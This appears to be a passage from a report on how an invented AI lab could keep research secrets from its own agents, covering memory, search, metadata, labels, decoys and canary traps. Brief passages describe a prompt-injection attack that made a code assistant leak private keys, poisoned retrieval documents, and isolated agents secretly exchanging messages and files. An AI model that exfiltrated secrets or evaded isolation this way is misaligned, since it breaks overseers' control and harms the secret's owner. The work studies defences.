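With both fragments, the agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time. It would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time if the two gains had added up, or 22 per cent if the fragments had acted as independent evidence, each multiplying the baseline 10 per cent odds of success by about 1.6. About 40 points of the 50-point gain therefore came from synergy, which separate tests of the two fragments would have missed.

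The small gains are much less certain than the large one. With 200 sessions per condition, the true gain from the summary alone could plausibly be from about −1 to 11 points, while the gain from both fragments is probably between 42 and 58. The real ranges would be wider, because five sessions on the same method tend to succeed or fail together. To detect a 5-point gain reliably, FrontierOrg would need around 700 sessions per condition, and preferably more methods.

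The baseline of 10 per cent might come from the agent naming the same four methods in every session and the other 36 in none. In that case, a well-read agent could find those four without any fragments, so FrontierOrg could stop spending effort on hiding their ideas. It would still have reason to hide the settings that made them work.

Testing whether the agent can build the methods would cost far more. At the model budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each project, 800 sessions would cost $2.4 million, excluding chips, so FrontierOrg might run this test on only a few methods. Suppose that, with both fragments, the agent's code reached the required performance in 4 per cent of sessions when it could not run experiments and in 25 per cent when it could. The fragments would then have revealed most of the ideas but few of the working recipes, and most of those recipes only to an agent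 that could run experiments.

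## Memory, shared tools and metadata as channels of aggregation

FrontierOrg's invented test gave the agent the summary and the storage request together. In ordinary work, the agent would have to come across both on its own. It could do so through an aggregation channel, which is any store, tool or trace that brings fragments from separate projects to one agent. Most of these channels exist because they make agents more useful, and the rules may permit every access an agent makes through them.

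### Notes that outlast a session

A language model keeps nothing after a session ends, so many companies give their agents a persistent memory. Software saves notes after each task and puts the most relevant ones back into the agent's context when a later task looks similar. Suppose an agent sorts storage requests for FrontierOrg's infrastructure team on Monday and saves a note that ALPINE wants to record prediction errors. On Thursday the same agent reads ALPINE's summary for SUMMIT, and the memory software retrieves Monday's note because both texts concern training data. The agent had permission to read both the requests and the summary at the time it read them.

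*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a crystallographer's preferred methods and parameters and writes them into a research group's shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarise the playbook and disclose the crystallographer's unpublished work. The agent saves whatever improves its performance and cannot tell which notes are safe to share.

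Designs that protect personal privacy can still expose research secrets. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes ShareMem, a memory system that pools reusable experience across users but keeps each user's preferences separate. The paper recommends safeguards against unintended sharing. However, a training trick that worked is about the most reusable experience FrontierOrg has, so a system like this would naturally put it in the shared memory.

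Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested how often memory leads an agent to state something that no single session contained. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the code used to book it in another. A public directory in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Later the agent gets an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list for the appointment, and an instruction not to volunteer private facts the task doesn't need.

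The test, called MemJoin, has 288 invented cases. Six memory systems each supplied the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with up to five saved items per task. The model stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts for 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system. The figure was 22.9 per cent with the full history in the model's context and zero with no history.

The memory systems did better than the full history partly because they lost clues. LangMem, which had the lowest disclosure rate, delivered all the sensitive details in only 60.2 per cent of attempts, while A-Mem, which had the highest, always delivered them. But saved notes sometimes seemed to make the clues easier to connect. In 15 of A-Mem's 40 disclosed cases, the model had not met the same threshold with the full history, although chance may explain some of these.

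MemJoin counts only what the model stated, so it misses any secret that the model worked out but did not state. The model also completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks with retrieved memories. An agent good enough for FrontierOrg to use might connect more of the clues or reveal less about them.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues removed shared identifiers and other connecting clues from some of the records. This could change whether the model stated the secret, even though all the sensitive details they checked were still visible. FrontierOrg would therefore gain little by deleting words such as "prediction error" from saved notes if it left in labels such as K7, which connect the records.

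Memories can also appear in unrelated work. In *PersistBench* (2026), the three most vulnerable scenario types had failure rates between 50.5 and 52.7 per cent. Personal or emotional memories leaked more often than neutral facts, so a note about storage would probably appear less often than one about somebody's health.

### When separation fails

A company may fail to keep its teams' agent memories separate even when it intends to. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between users to searches over a pooled store that returned other users' entries. Dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership before the text reached the agent each blocked the leaks.

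Those checks have to cover every route to a record. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service whose documented rules let an agent read another group's records only if the agent had trust level 2 or higher. An agent at level 1 could also read a record if it had the record's identifier, because the software checked only that both groups belonged to the same customer. After a fix on 31 May 2026, none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded. The equivalent flaw at FrontierOrg would be checking that an agent worked for the company but not whether it worked in ALPINE.

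An attacker can also try to extract the notes from the agent itself. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) found that carefully written prompts could make agents reveal stored records of earlier interactions, even when the attacker knew nothing about the agent's internal workings. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) studies extraction from agents whose main protection is a separate memory for each user. In its most restrictive scenario, the attacker can trigger the attack only once and has no continuing session.

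Deleting a dangerous note may not help if the agent can work out its contents again. According to *MemLeak* (2026), systems that deleted text memories leaked almost nothing, while one that only suppressed them in its answers leaked 17 per cent. But when systems kept a user's photographs, models could recover some of the deleted facts from them, for example by recognising a profession from objects in the background. Of 36 such leaks, 26 required visual evidence that the remaining text didn't provide. If FrontierOrg deleted an agent's conclusion about ALPINE but kept its notes on the summary and the storage request, the agent could reach the same conclusion the next time it retrieved both.

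The most direct remedy is to give each compartment a separate memory, with no search across compartments. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a way to check whether such a separation works. It plants invented private facts in files with neutral names, such as a half-completed loan application called form.txt, and lets the agent come across them during ordinary tasks. It then searches for those facts in the user's own memory store and in other users' stores. FrontierOrg could plant invented project details in SUMMIT's folders and search the other compartments' memories for them.

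An agent with a separate memory for each compartment would lose some of the benefit of learning from other teams' work. In the experiments on research lessons described earlier, lessons from other settings helped agents find better improvements. Separate memories also can't stop SUMMIT's agent from combining the summary and the storage request, since SUMMIT's own memory may hold both.

### Search tools and code assistants

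A company's search tool usually reads everything in advance to build an index, so it needs wider permissions than any employee has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar danger, which they call "autocomplete and code assistant leakage". An assistant that was trained on a company's whole codebase, or can search it, may suggest a few lines from a repository that the user can't open, even if the user didn't ask for the secret or know it existed. If an engineer in SUMMIT began writing a function to select training texts, the assistant might complete it with ALPINE's code.

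An attacker could also exploit an assistant with this kind of access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a weakness that researchers demonstrated in GitHub Copilot Chat in 2025. Instructions hidden from the victim made the assistant leak source code and secrets from private repositories, including access keys for Amazon's cloud service.

FrontierOrg can prevent much of the leakage through search by limiting the assistant to its user's permissions and keeping a separate index for each compartment. Leakage through training is harder to prevent, because nobody can apply an employee's permissions to knowledge already in a model's weights. From level 2, RAND's framework requires a review before a company trains a model on documents that contain insights, and restricts the model to the same security boundary as those documents. FrontierOrg would have to draw that boundary around ALPINE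 rather than the whole company. The level 4 ban on cloud-based code assistants covers only outside suppliers, so it would not stop an internal assistant from carrying code between compartments.

A search index can also leak information without returning a document. *Agents That Know Too Much* warns that search scores can show whether a particular document is in the index. Attackers can also partly recover a text from its embedding, the list of numbers that a search tool uses to compare texts by meaning. Hiding only the final search results therefore leaves some information exposed.

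A search tool makes mosaic inference easier even if it enforces permissions perfectly. A person looking for information on training data might read hundreds of tickets before finding the storage request, or might never find it. A semantic search can return it in a second, along with a budget line and a complaint about slow disks that describe the same need in different words. Choosing which records to connect was one of the harder tasks in the tests of multi-step reasoning, and a good index does much of that selection for the agent.

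### Messages between agents

When several agents divide a task, much of what they tell one another never reaches the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks of sensitive data in systems where a coordinating agent assigns work to others. Messages between agents leaked at a rate of 68.8 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent for final outputs. An audit of outputs alone would have missed 41.7 per cent of the violations. In FrontierOrg's case, the dataset plan might contain nothing about ALPINE even though the agents discussed the recipe openly in the messages behind it.

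If one channel is closed, information may move through another. The survey of memory security describes agents that researchers had given harmful goals. When the researchers disabled the agents' memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files. FrontierOrg would have to look for every place where one session can write and another can read, including temporary folders, comment fields and job names.

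It might hope to avoid this search by making each agent's output safe on its own. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines whether such local limits protect a chain, in which each agent passes its output to the next. Agent i has its own secret, Sᵢ, and produces an output, Oᵢ. The local limit is that the output may reveal at most εᵢ about that secret, measured as mutual information:

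I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

An adversary sees only the last output, O_N, and tries to learn about all N secrets. The paper's theorem gives an upper bound on what that output can reveal:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

The weight on each agent's limit doubles with every agent that comes after it. For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits, while the limits add up to only 0.5 bits. According to the paper, small local leaks can grow exponentially along a chain.

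The theorem doesn't prove that this growth occurs, because an upper bound only rules out larger leaks. A shorter argument from the same assumptions gives a tighter bound. An agent's output reveals at most as much about all the secrets so far as the agent's own leak plus what the incoming message had already revealed.

I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ + I(Oᵢ₋₁; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

Applying this from the first agent to the last gives ε₁ + … + ε_N, which is 0.5 bits in the example. The doubling appears because the published proof counts the earlier leaks again at every step.

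The paper's experiments don't settle the matter either. On medical questions, average leakage for LLaMA-7B rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. This figure measures how much each agent's output revealed about its own secret, an amount the theorem keeps within fixed limits. The rise shows that individual agents leaked more in longer chains, but it is little evidence of whether a chain amplifies small leaks. Training that penalised leakage lowered the five-agent figure to 0.14, while success on harmless questions fell from 87 to 81 per cent.

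Local limits can still fail completely when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent and that a later agent can learn about an earlier secret only through the message it receives. In the K7 example, an ALPINE agent reports that run K7 won, which by itself reveals nothing about the recipe. An agent in SUMMIT then looks up the label in the shared spreadsheet and writes the settings into its plan. Both agents have respected a limit of zero, because the ALPINE agent leaked zero bits and the SUMMIT agent had no secret to leak, but the plan reveals all five bits. Shared background knowledge matters more here than the length of the chain.

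### What a job scheduler reveals

Metadata is information about a piece of work rather than its content, such as a job's name, size or running time. Companies often let everyone see it because teams that share a cluster need to know when chips will be free. In this invented example, SUMMIT's agent knows from its own work that FrontierOrg trains on 10 billion texts, and the company's scheduler shows the following records.

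| What the agent can see | What it might conclude | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ALPINE runs 32 jobs of equal size, each for six hours on 64 chips | The team is comparing 32 variants | It is repeating one variant to measure random variation |
| The label K7 returns on 512 chips, then 4,096, then 20,000 | K7 won, and its advantage lasted as the runs grew | K7 is the standard method used for comparison |
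| The last job books 21 days, when the previous large model took 35 on as many chips | K7 needs about 40 per cent less computing power | The new model is smaller |
| Each K7 job writes a 40-gigabyte file and replaces it 12 times | K7 keeps one changing number for every text | The file is an ordinary log of about that size |
| A failed job reports "sampler: score file missing" | The numbers affect which texts the model sees | The sampler only copies the scores for later analysis |
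| A request for K7's settings returns "access denied", while an invented name returns "no such file" | The settings exist and somebody is protecting them | Somebody set the permissions wrongly |

The file size is the most revealing record. Forty gigabytes divided among 10 billion texts is four bytes each, enough for one ordinary decimal number. Prediction error fits well, since it changes as the model learns, which would explain why the numbers were replaced 12 times. A fixed quality score would not need replacing. The number can't be the text's position in a list either, because four bytes can count only to about 4.3 billion.

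Each conclusion could be wrong, but together they plausibly suggest that ALPINE chooses texts by a score that changes during training and saves about 40 per cent of the computing power. The agent would have reached this account without the summary, the storage request or any ALPINE document. It still wouldn't know whether the recipe favours high or low scores, how quickly the preference changes or what the other settings are. None of the studies of agent privacy described here tests a scheduler, so how often a real agent would infer this much is unknown.

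RAND's framework only partly covers metadata. From level 2 up, it requires keeping details of insights out of the metadata and error messages of public services, but this doesn't address SUMMIT's agent, which is inside the company. The level 4 rule against shared services could require a separate scheduler for ALPINE, and perhaps a separate cluster, which would be expensive when one job needs 20,000 chips.

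FrontierOrg could also take cheaper measures. It could let other teams see only the times when chips will be free, reserve the full records for the cluster's managers, and return the same message for a forbidden file as for a missing one. It could also give each job a new random label, so that others couldn't follow K7's move to larger clusters. Disguising a job's length by booking real chips would cost more. Booking 28 days for a 21-day run would leave 20,000 chips idle for a week, or about 3.4 million chip-hours. Employees would also lose some information they use. An engineer whose job fails needs a specific error message, and the agent helping that engineer will read it too.

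### Labels that follow the text

Separate memories and narrower permissions control what an agent can open. Information-flow control governs what happens afterwards by labelling each piece of information and carrying the label over to anything made from it. RAND's framework applies this to files. At level 3, labels on sensitive files record the compartment and handling rules, and the operating system can block copies to unauthorised folders. At level 4, file tainting extends the labels to copies, exports and intermediate files. Software then blocks any attempt to write labelled data to an unauthorised destination unless someone grants an exemption, which the software logs.

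An agent makes this tracking harder because it reads many files together and writes new text. No file system can trace each sentence of a dataset plan to the document it came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) takes the cautious approach of giving everything the model writes the labels of everything in its context. If LOW and HIGH are the only labels, one HIGH document makes the whole output HIGH. This approach never drops a label the output should have, but it adds many unnecessary ones.

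Suppose the summary carries an ALPINE label. Once SUMMIT's agent has read it, the agent's next email about a broken disk has the label too, and so do its saved notes. Another agent that reads those notes passes the label on. Researchers call this label creep.

The label can spread quickly as agents read each other's notes. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with persistent memory, one of them has read the summary, and each agent reads notes from three others chosen at random every day. The expected number of labelled agents rises to about 4 on the first day, 62 on the third and 600 on the fifth, and by the end of the week almost every agent carries the label. FrontierOrg must then either treat nearly all its agents' work as ALPINE material or start ignoring the labels.

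In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could slow the spread. Their simulation used no language models. It ran tasks of 20 linked steps, some of which introduced sensitive data, and measured the share of steps that took place under a HIGH label. Agents could not lose a label once they had it.

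With five working agents and four sensitive steps, routing all messages through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the share of HIGH steps, compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. The coordinator collects labels from every agent whose messages it forwards and passes them on. Connecting the agents in a ring added about 3 points. Across nine arrangements, those with more direct links had fewer HIGH steps (correlation −0.96).

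Using more agents also reduced the spread, but it increased the number of links to monitor, from 10 among five fully connected agents to 190 among 20. Concentrating the sensitive steps on a few agents helped without adding links, which supports FrontierOrg's practice of putting ALPINE's work in one place. No arrangement prevented the loss entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to remove labels.

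One way to reduce label creep is to remove labels that the output doesn't need. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each action that an agent took with its tools. For an agent running on Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, but in 3.9 per cent of episodes it missed a real flow and so removed a necessary label.

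### Conclusions without a label

The main problem with mosaic inference is that the fragments may have no labels to begin with, and removing labels more accurately doesn't solve it. The storage request is an ordinary ticket and the papers are public. If ALPINE's staff also removed the label from the summary when they approved it for SUMMIT, all three sources are LOW. Under the labelling rule, anything made from LOW sources is LOW, so the agent's conclusion about prediction error can be shared anywhere in the company.

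If ALPINE's staff leave the label on the summary, it spreads through SUMMIT's work and blocks ordinary tasks, but if they remove it, the software can't recognise when a conclusion depends on the summary. *Agents That Know Too Much* recommends information-flow control as the only mechanism it surveyed that covers both combined disclosures and inference across sessions. That is reasonable when somebody has labelled the clues, but a label records where a text came from, and a mosaic is sensitive because of what a reader can conclude from it.

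FrontierOrg could compare the conclusion with the secret itself. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate language model to check an agent's proposed output against the relevant protected records. This checker returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It can recognise a restatement that a search for fixed patterns would miss. Measures of textual similarity also fail on short or reworded outputs. The system gives the checker only records that labels have connected to the output, but FrontierOrg could give it ALPINE's recipe and have it check every plan that SUMMIT's agents write. It might then catch the sentence about prediction error even though none of the sources had a label.

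The checker would also give agents a new way to test guesses. An agent that wrote 32 plans, each with a different recipe, could learn the right one from the plan that the checker blocked. To prevent this, the checker would have to alert a security officer without notifying the agent, and the officer would have to hold back other plans at random so that a delay didn't reveal a match. FrontierOrg would also have to store and protect ALPINE's recipe in another system. If the agent used its conclusion without writing it down, for instance by choosing texts that suited the recipe, the checker might find no match.

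### Limits based on exposure history

The remaining option is to stop the agent from collecting enough fragments to reach a conclusion. The simplest way is to limit how many items it can retrieve. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, returns five items per request by default and at most 1,000. But a caller can repeat the request until it has everything an agent stored, so the designers plan a total budget for each agent. Limiting the number of items also ignores their content, so ten notes about broken disks count the same as ten about ALPINE.

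RAND's level 3 monitoring raises an alert when somebody repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. An agent that only reads, and gets its fragments from public tickets, would not trigger this alert.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing simple HIGH or LOW labels with estimates of how much information a text carries about its source. FrontierOrg could add up these estimates in each exposure history. In the earlier example with 15 bits, the summary removed 3 bits of uncertainty about ALPINE's recipe and the job metadata removed 2. With a budget of 4 bits, a session could read either one but not both. The Chinese Wall model would impose a similar choice, but someone would have to name the forbidden pair in advance.

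Adding up the estimates works badly when fragments are dangerous only in combination. The spreadsheet and the schedule that share the label K7 are each estimated at zero bits, so a session could read both without using any of its budget. FrontierOrg would have to estimate some combinations by experiment, and it can't test them all. It would also have to set a single budget for all sessions that share a memory, or an agent could read the summary in one session and the job metadata in the next.

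A budget can also interfere with legitimate work. SUMMIT's agent needs the job records to book its own small training runs, so a session that had read the summary could no longer see when chips were free. FrontierOrg could give the booking to a separate session that has read nothing about ALPINE and returns only a start time.

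## Decoys, chaff and canary traps

Separate memories, labels and budgets all reduce the number of true fragments an agent can collect. FrontierOrg could also plant false fragments, and which ones it should plant depends on its goal.

A decoy is a false version meant to be believed. ALPINE could leave a document in a shared folder that describes the recipe as sorting texts by length, hoping that a curious reader would accept it and stop looking. The cover stories a database can hold through polyinstantiation are also decoys. Chaff is false material that hides the true item among many, so ALPINE might store its real recipe beside seven invented ones. A canary trap is a variant marked to identify who leaked it.

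People often confuse decoys, chaff and canary traps. For example, Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’* (2021) describes software that makes chaff. The software is meant to make a thief's work harder and doesn't identify anybody.

### One altered recipe for each recipient

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place canary traps at level 4 and call them "deliberate misinformation". The owner gives out slightly altered training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents, each unique to its recipient, and watches for them outside authorised channels. If one turns up, it points to the user, group or compartment that leaked or mishandled it.

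Suppose ALPINE's recipe raises the difficulty of its texts over the first 60 per cent of training. Three other teams need to know roughly how long this takes, so ALPINE tells one 58 per cent, another 61 and the third 64. If a former employee later joins a rival company and gives the figure as 64 in slides there, ALPINE knows which team to question first. The changes have to be small because the teams will act on the altered figures.

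Varying one number is enough to tell three teams apart. To distinguish 30,000 agents, FrontierOrg would need at least 15 independent alterations with two versions each, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. A long document has room for that many, but a two-paragraph summary probably doesn't.

### Writing a believable fake

A thief who steals a thousand files will probably search them for expected keywords first, so random text is useless as chaff. *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (2018) therefore recommends building each fake from the real document, with about 70 per cent of the words in common, and spreading the changes throughout the text, because a real document's valuable content is seldom confined to one formula.

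Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues (2019), in *FORGE*, automated this for engineering and design documents. Their software mapped the concepts in a document, chose central ones and replaced them with related concepts. To find the replacements it needed an ontology, which is a structured map of a field's concepts and takes experts a long time to build. Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft*, removed that requirement. Their system, WE-FORGE, works in four steps:

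1. It reads thousands of documents from the field and groups words that occur in similar contexts.
2. It ranks the nouns in the real document by how important they are to that document.
3. It replaces at least four of the fairly important ones with words from the same groups. In the more successful version it picks the replacements partly at random.
4. It favours sets of fakes that differ from one another, and the document's author can change any replacement that looks wrong.

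Abdibayev and colleagues tested the fakes on ten computer science patents and ten chemistry patents. Readers saw each real patent among 12 fakes and chose the three they thought most likely to be genuine. A random first guess would be right 8 per cent of the time. On the computer science patents, workers hired online were right 23 per cent of the time and graduate students in the subject 31 per cent. On the chemistry patents, online workers were right about 12 per cent of the time.

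The researchers count this as successful deception, and most first choices were wrong. But the students did four times as well as chance after spending about 90 seconds on each document, and the real patent was among their three choices 52 per cent of the time. A thief who tested documents in the order of the students' choices, and then the rest at random, would need about 4.8 tests on average to find the real patent, compared with 7 if he had no clues. The chaff would therefore have kept much of its value against these readers, who could not run experiments or spend a week on the task.

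Later systems write better fakes. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022) blanks out parts of the document and has a language model fill them in. In *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues found that replacement words deceive better when they are about as surprising in context as the originals.

Unlike the human readers, an agent can compare all the versions word by word. For a batch of four fakes, WE-FORGE's settings required it to replace each selected word in at least two of them. If it replaced each word in only two, the original word would still appear in three of the five documents. An agent could then rebuild the real document by taking the most common word in each position, without understanding the subject.

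The same settings also left the most important words unchanged, because replacing them makes a fake easier to spot. If prediction error were the central concept of ALPINE's recipe, every fake might mention it too, and the chaff would then confirm that concept while hiding the recipe's settings.

### Stores that mislead the thief

Newer work mixes false facts into a whole collection of real ones. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to protect knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a link from a drug to the disease it treats. A language model answers questions by looking up the relevant links.

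The AURA system first looks for the smallest set of entities that touches every link in the graph. It then generates false links and invented entities around each of these, and keeps the one that changes a model's answers most. Every item in the graph, true or false, carries a flag under an innocuous name such as "remark", encrypted so that a thief without the key can't read it. The owner's software decrypts the flags and discards the false items before the model sees them.

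With the key, the system gave exactly the same answers as it had from the clean graph, and total response time rose by at most about 14 per cent. Without the key, four models got wrong at least 94 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly from the clean graph. Standard anomaly-detection tools found at most about 4 per cent of the false items. A stronger tool, which Wang and colleagues had trained on the clean graph to give the thief an unrealistic advantage, removed 19.8 per cent, but the models still got 82 per cent of the questions wrong.

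These results overstate the protection against a suspicious research agent, because the prompts told the models to use only what they retrieved. Even so, when a model saw two release years for one film, it sometimes ignored the instruction and picked the right year from its own knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that this would rarely happen with proprietary facts, which a model has never seen. That is plausible for unpublished drug data, but less so for ALPINE's recipe, which consists largely of published techniques that the agent knows well.

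They also assume that the thief has no team of experts to check the graph, because anyone with such a team could build their own. An agent with expert knowledge weakens this assumption, since checking a finished recipe takes much less work than inventing one.

The keys cause a different problem inside FrontierOrg. SUMMIT's agent is allowed to read ALPINE's summary but not to learn the recipe. If the agent has the key, false items in the summary won't mislead it. Otherwise, it will plan Dr. Chen's dataset from false information.

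Two studies have tested decoys against AI agents attacking computer networks. *Perry* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90 per cent of its commands on fake resources. The model stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none with them, too small a difference to show that the decoys prevented theft. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, found that a smaller model ignored every decoy it did not need and took a real access key that somebody had left exposed. The decoys led to detection in 19 of 20 defended sessions but had no measurable preventive effect beyond that of ordinary security. Ghifiardi concludes that a trap must be on the attacker's path to be useful.

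### What seven false recipes are worth

If a thief steals ALPINE's recipe along with seven equally plausible false ones, the thief needs log₂ 8, or 3, more bits of information to identify the true one. If the thief tests the recipes one at a time, success is equally likely on any test from the first to the eighth. The false recipes therefore raise the average number of tests from one to (1 + 2 + … + 8) ÷ 8, or 4.5.

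ALPINE's protection is at most the number of remaining candidate recipes multiplied by the cost of one test, so it depends on how cheaply the thief can tell the recipes apart. The table uses the earlier invented prices of $5 million for a full-size run and $2,000 for a small one.

| What the thief has | Plausible recipes | Bits missing | Average full-size tests | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
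| The true recipe alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | $5 million |
| Seven equally plausible false recipes as well | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | $22.5 million |
| The same eight, but six conflict with known results | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | $7.5 million |
| The same eight, but small runs expose all the false ones | 1 | 0 | 1 | $5 million, plus at most $16,000 |

In the second row, the chaff costs the thief an extra $17.5 million. In the last row it costs at most $16,000, which is probably less than ALPINE spent writing seven believable recipes. Scientific American describes the same burden for someone who steals a drug formula hidden among fakes. Chaff may work better in chemistry than in machine learning, because a laboratory test is often slower and more expensive than a small training run.

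An agent may be able to spot a false recipe without running anything. In the earlier example, the job scheduler's records showed that K7's 40-gigabyte file, with one number for each text, changed 12 times during training. A false recipe that sorted texts by length would conflict with these records, because the length of a text never changes. Another might combine a batch size and a learning rate that published experiments have shown to fail together. *Automatic Detection of Fake File Systems* identifies such discrepancies as the key to detecting deception, because elaborate deceptions are hard to keep consistent. Agents are well suited to the patient searching needed to find them. To keep the chaff convincing, ALPINE would have to falsify the scheduler's records too.

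Chaff can even help an agent using mosaic inference. In the earlier calculation, SUMMIT's agent had narrowed 32,768 recipes down to 32. If it then found ALPINE's eight documents and knew that one was genuine, it would have at most eight recipes left, a gain of at least 2 bits from the chaff. Chaff is useful only where a thief would otherwise find just the true recipe, so ALPINE should keep it inside the compartment, beside the real file.

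### A mark that has to survive thinking

A canary trap works only if the mark survives in the leaked material. It usually does when a thief copies the text directly, but it may disappear when an agent reads the document and writes down its conclusions.

The closest measurements come from research on watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that software can detect. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), after a small model paraphrased watermarked text once, the software detected only 34.9 per cent of the texts from one model and 57 per cent from another, although the paraphrases kept most of the meaning. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), detection of the better of two watermarks was down to 32 per cent after one paraphrase and 17 per cent after three, at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that longer texts recover some of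 the signal. That would help with a stolen report, but the sentence "ALPINE weights examples by prediction error" is too short to carry much of a pattern.

Watermarks made of invented facts survive rewording much better than those based on word choice. *SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds short documents about things that don't exist, such as an imaginary drug called Xylophine-9, to a company's document store. If somebody else's system can describe Xylophine-9, it is probably using a copy of the store. The owner can also give each user a different set of inventions, which makes them a canary trap. Before any rewording, questions about 50 invented facts got matching answers for 47 in a medical collection and 39 in a collection of web pages. After a model paraphrased the retrieved text, the figures were 45 and 26, still far more than would be expected by chance. A word-choice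 watermark on the medical collection became undetectable after the same paraphrasing.

A planted fact can survive paraphrase but may not survive inference, because a conclusion leaves out most of the facts behind it. SUMMIT's agent would have no reason to mention an imaginary project when it explained how ALPINE trains its models. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) describes a similar effect in training data, where models readily memorise very unusual canaries but seldom reproduce them in generated text because they don't fit with the rest of it. A mark will reach the agent's conclusion only if it is in something the conclusion depends on, such as the measure of difficulty, but then it also misleads everyone else who relies on that information.

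Small numerical marks are also easy to lose. An agent that was told 61 per cent might write "about 60", and one that tuned the setting in its own experiments would end up near the best value, whatever ALPINE had told it. An agent that read all three teams' versions and averaged 58, 61 and 64 would get 61, which would implicate only the second team.

A match can also occur without a leak. Kwok and colleagues compared their invented entities with an older method that plants false relations between real things. Systems that had never contained the planted facts gave matching answers to up to 29 per cent of questions about the false relations, but to at most 1 per cent of those about the invented entities. A training setting resembles the older kind of mark, since a rival may choose 61 per cent for its own reasons, so ALPINE would need several matching alterations before it accused anyone.

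The company may never see the output it would need to check. Wang and colleagues point out that a watermark is useless when the thief uses the stolen data privately, and a rival that trained its next model with ALPINE's recipe would not publish the settings. Within FrontierOrg, the company can inspect what its agents write, but the exposure histories there already show which sessions read the summary. Canary traps are therefore more useful against people who copy documents than against agents that infer.

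### False results in the laboratory's own work

Any believable falsehood about training can also mislead FrontierOrg's own researchers. Kwok and colleagues measured this harm on two tests that require a model to combine several documents. False relations between real things lowered the number of correct answers by 5.3 and 8.5 per cent compared with a clean store. Invented entities lowered it by 0.8 per cent on one test and not at all on the other, because ordinary questions rarely retrieved them. A decoy about sorting texts by length is of the harmful kind, because it falsely relates real techniques that SUMMIT's agent might well search for.

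Few such documents are needed. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which five false documents changed an undefended system's answer to a chosen question more than 90 per cent of the time. The attackers wrote them to look relevant to the question and to state a wrong answer, as a good decoy would. Seven false recipes in a store that SUMMIT's agent could search would be more than enough. *TriShieldRAG* offers a defence that cut the success rate of a simple attack from 79 to 1 per cent, but it is designed on the assumption that false documents are a minority, and here seven of the eight recipes would be false.

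Deleting the decoys later would not undo all the damage. If an agent saves a note about a false recipe, the note remains after ALPINE withdraws the document. AURA's encrypted flag is attached to the original record, not to what an agent writes about it in its own words, so the filter can't recognise the note as false and other agents may retrieve it for months.

Decoys could have a more lasting effect through training. If FrontierOrg fine-tuned a model on internal documents, it would have to remove every decoy first or risk teaching the model false methods. Marked variants might also increase unintended memorisation. Auditors sometimes insert made-up secrets into training data to see whether a model memorises them, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that inserting more of them can sharply increase unintended memorisation. It is unclear whether slightly altered recipes would have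 the same effect, since they look much more like ordinary documents.

Someone must also keep a list of the fakes. Abdibayev and colleagues put a code in each document, which legitimate users check with a private key. Such keys work well for a store with thousands of items, but with only eight recipes the secret is a number from one to eight, which an employee can easily remember and mention in passing. ALPINE's own agents also need that number, so it must be available wherever they work. If the list is lost or out of date, ALPINE may spend $5 million training a model with one of its own fakes.

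### Deceiving one's own agents

Even a laboratory that could do all this might reasonably refuse, because it could no longer rely on its agents. An agent that doesn't know about the decoys may build months of work on one. If it does know, it may doubt true documents too, and dismiss a report of a failed experiment or a safety warning as fake. It may also spend computing power checking results the laboratory already has. When an agent makes an odd recommendation, its supervisors would first have to find out whether it reasoned badly or read a decoy.

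Automatic alarms make this worse because they rely on legitimate users never touching a decoy. In Ghifiardi's tests, one legitimate agent also touched a decoy, and an alarm that cuts off anyone who does so would have stopped its work. An agent that reads every ticket it can would set off such alarms regularly.

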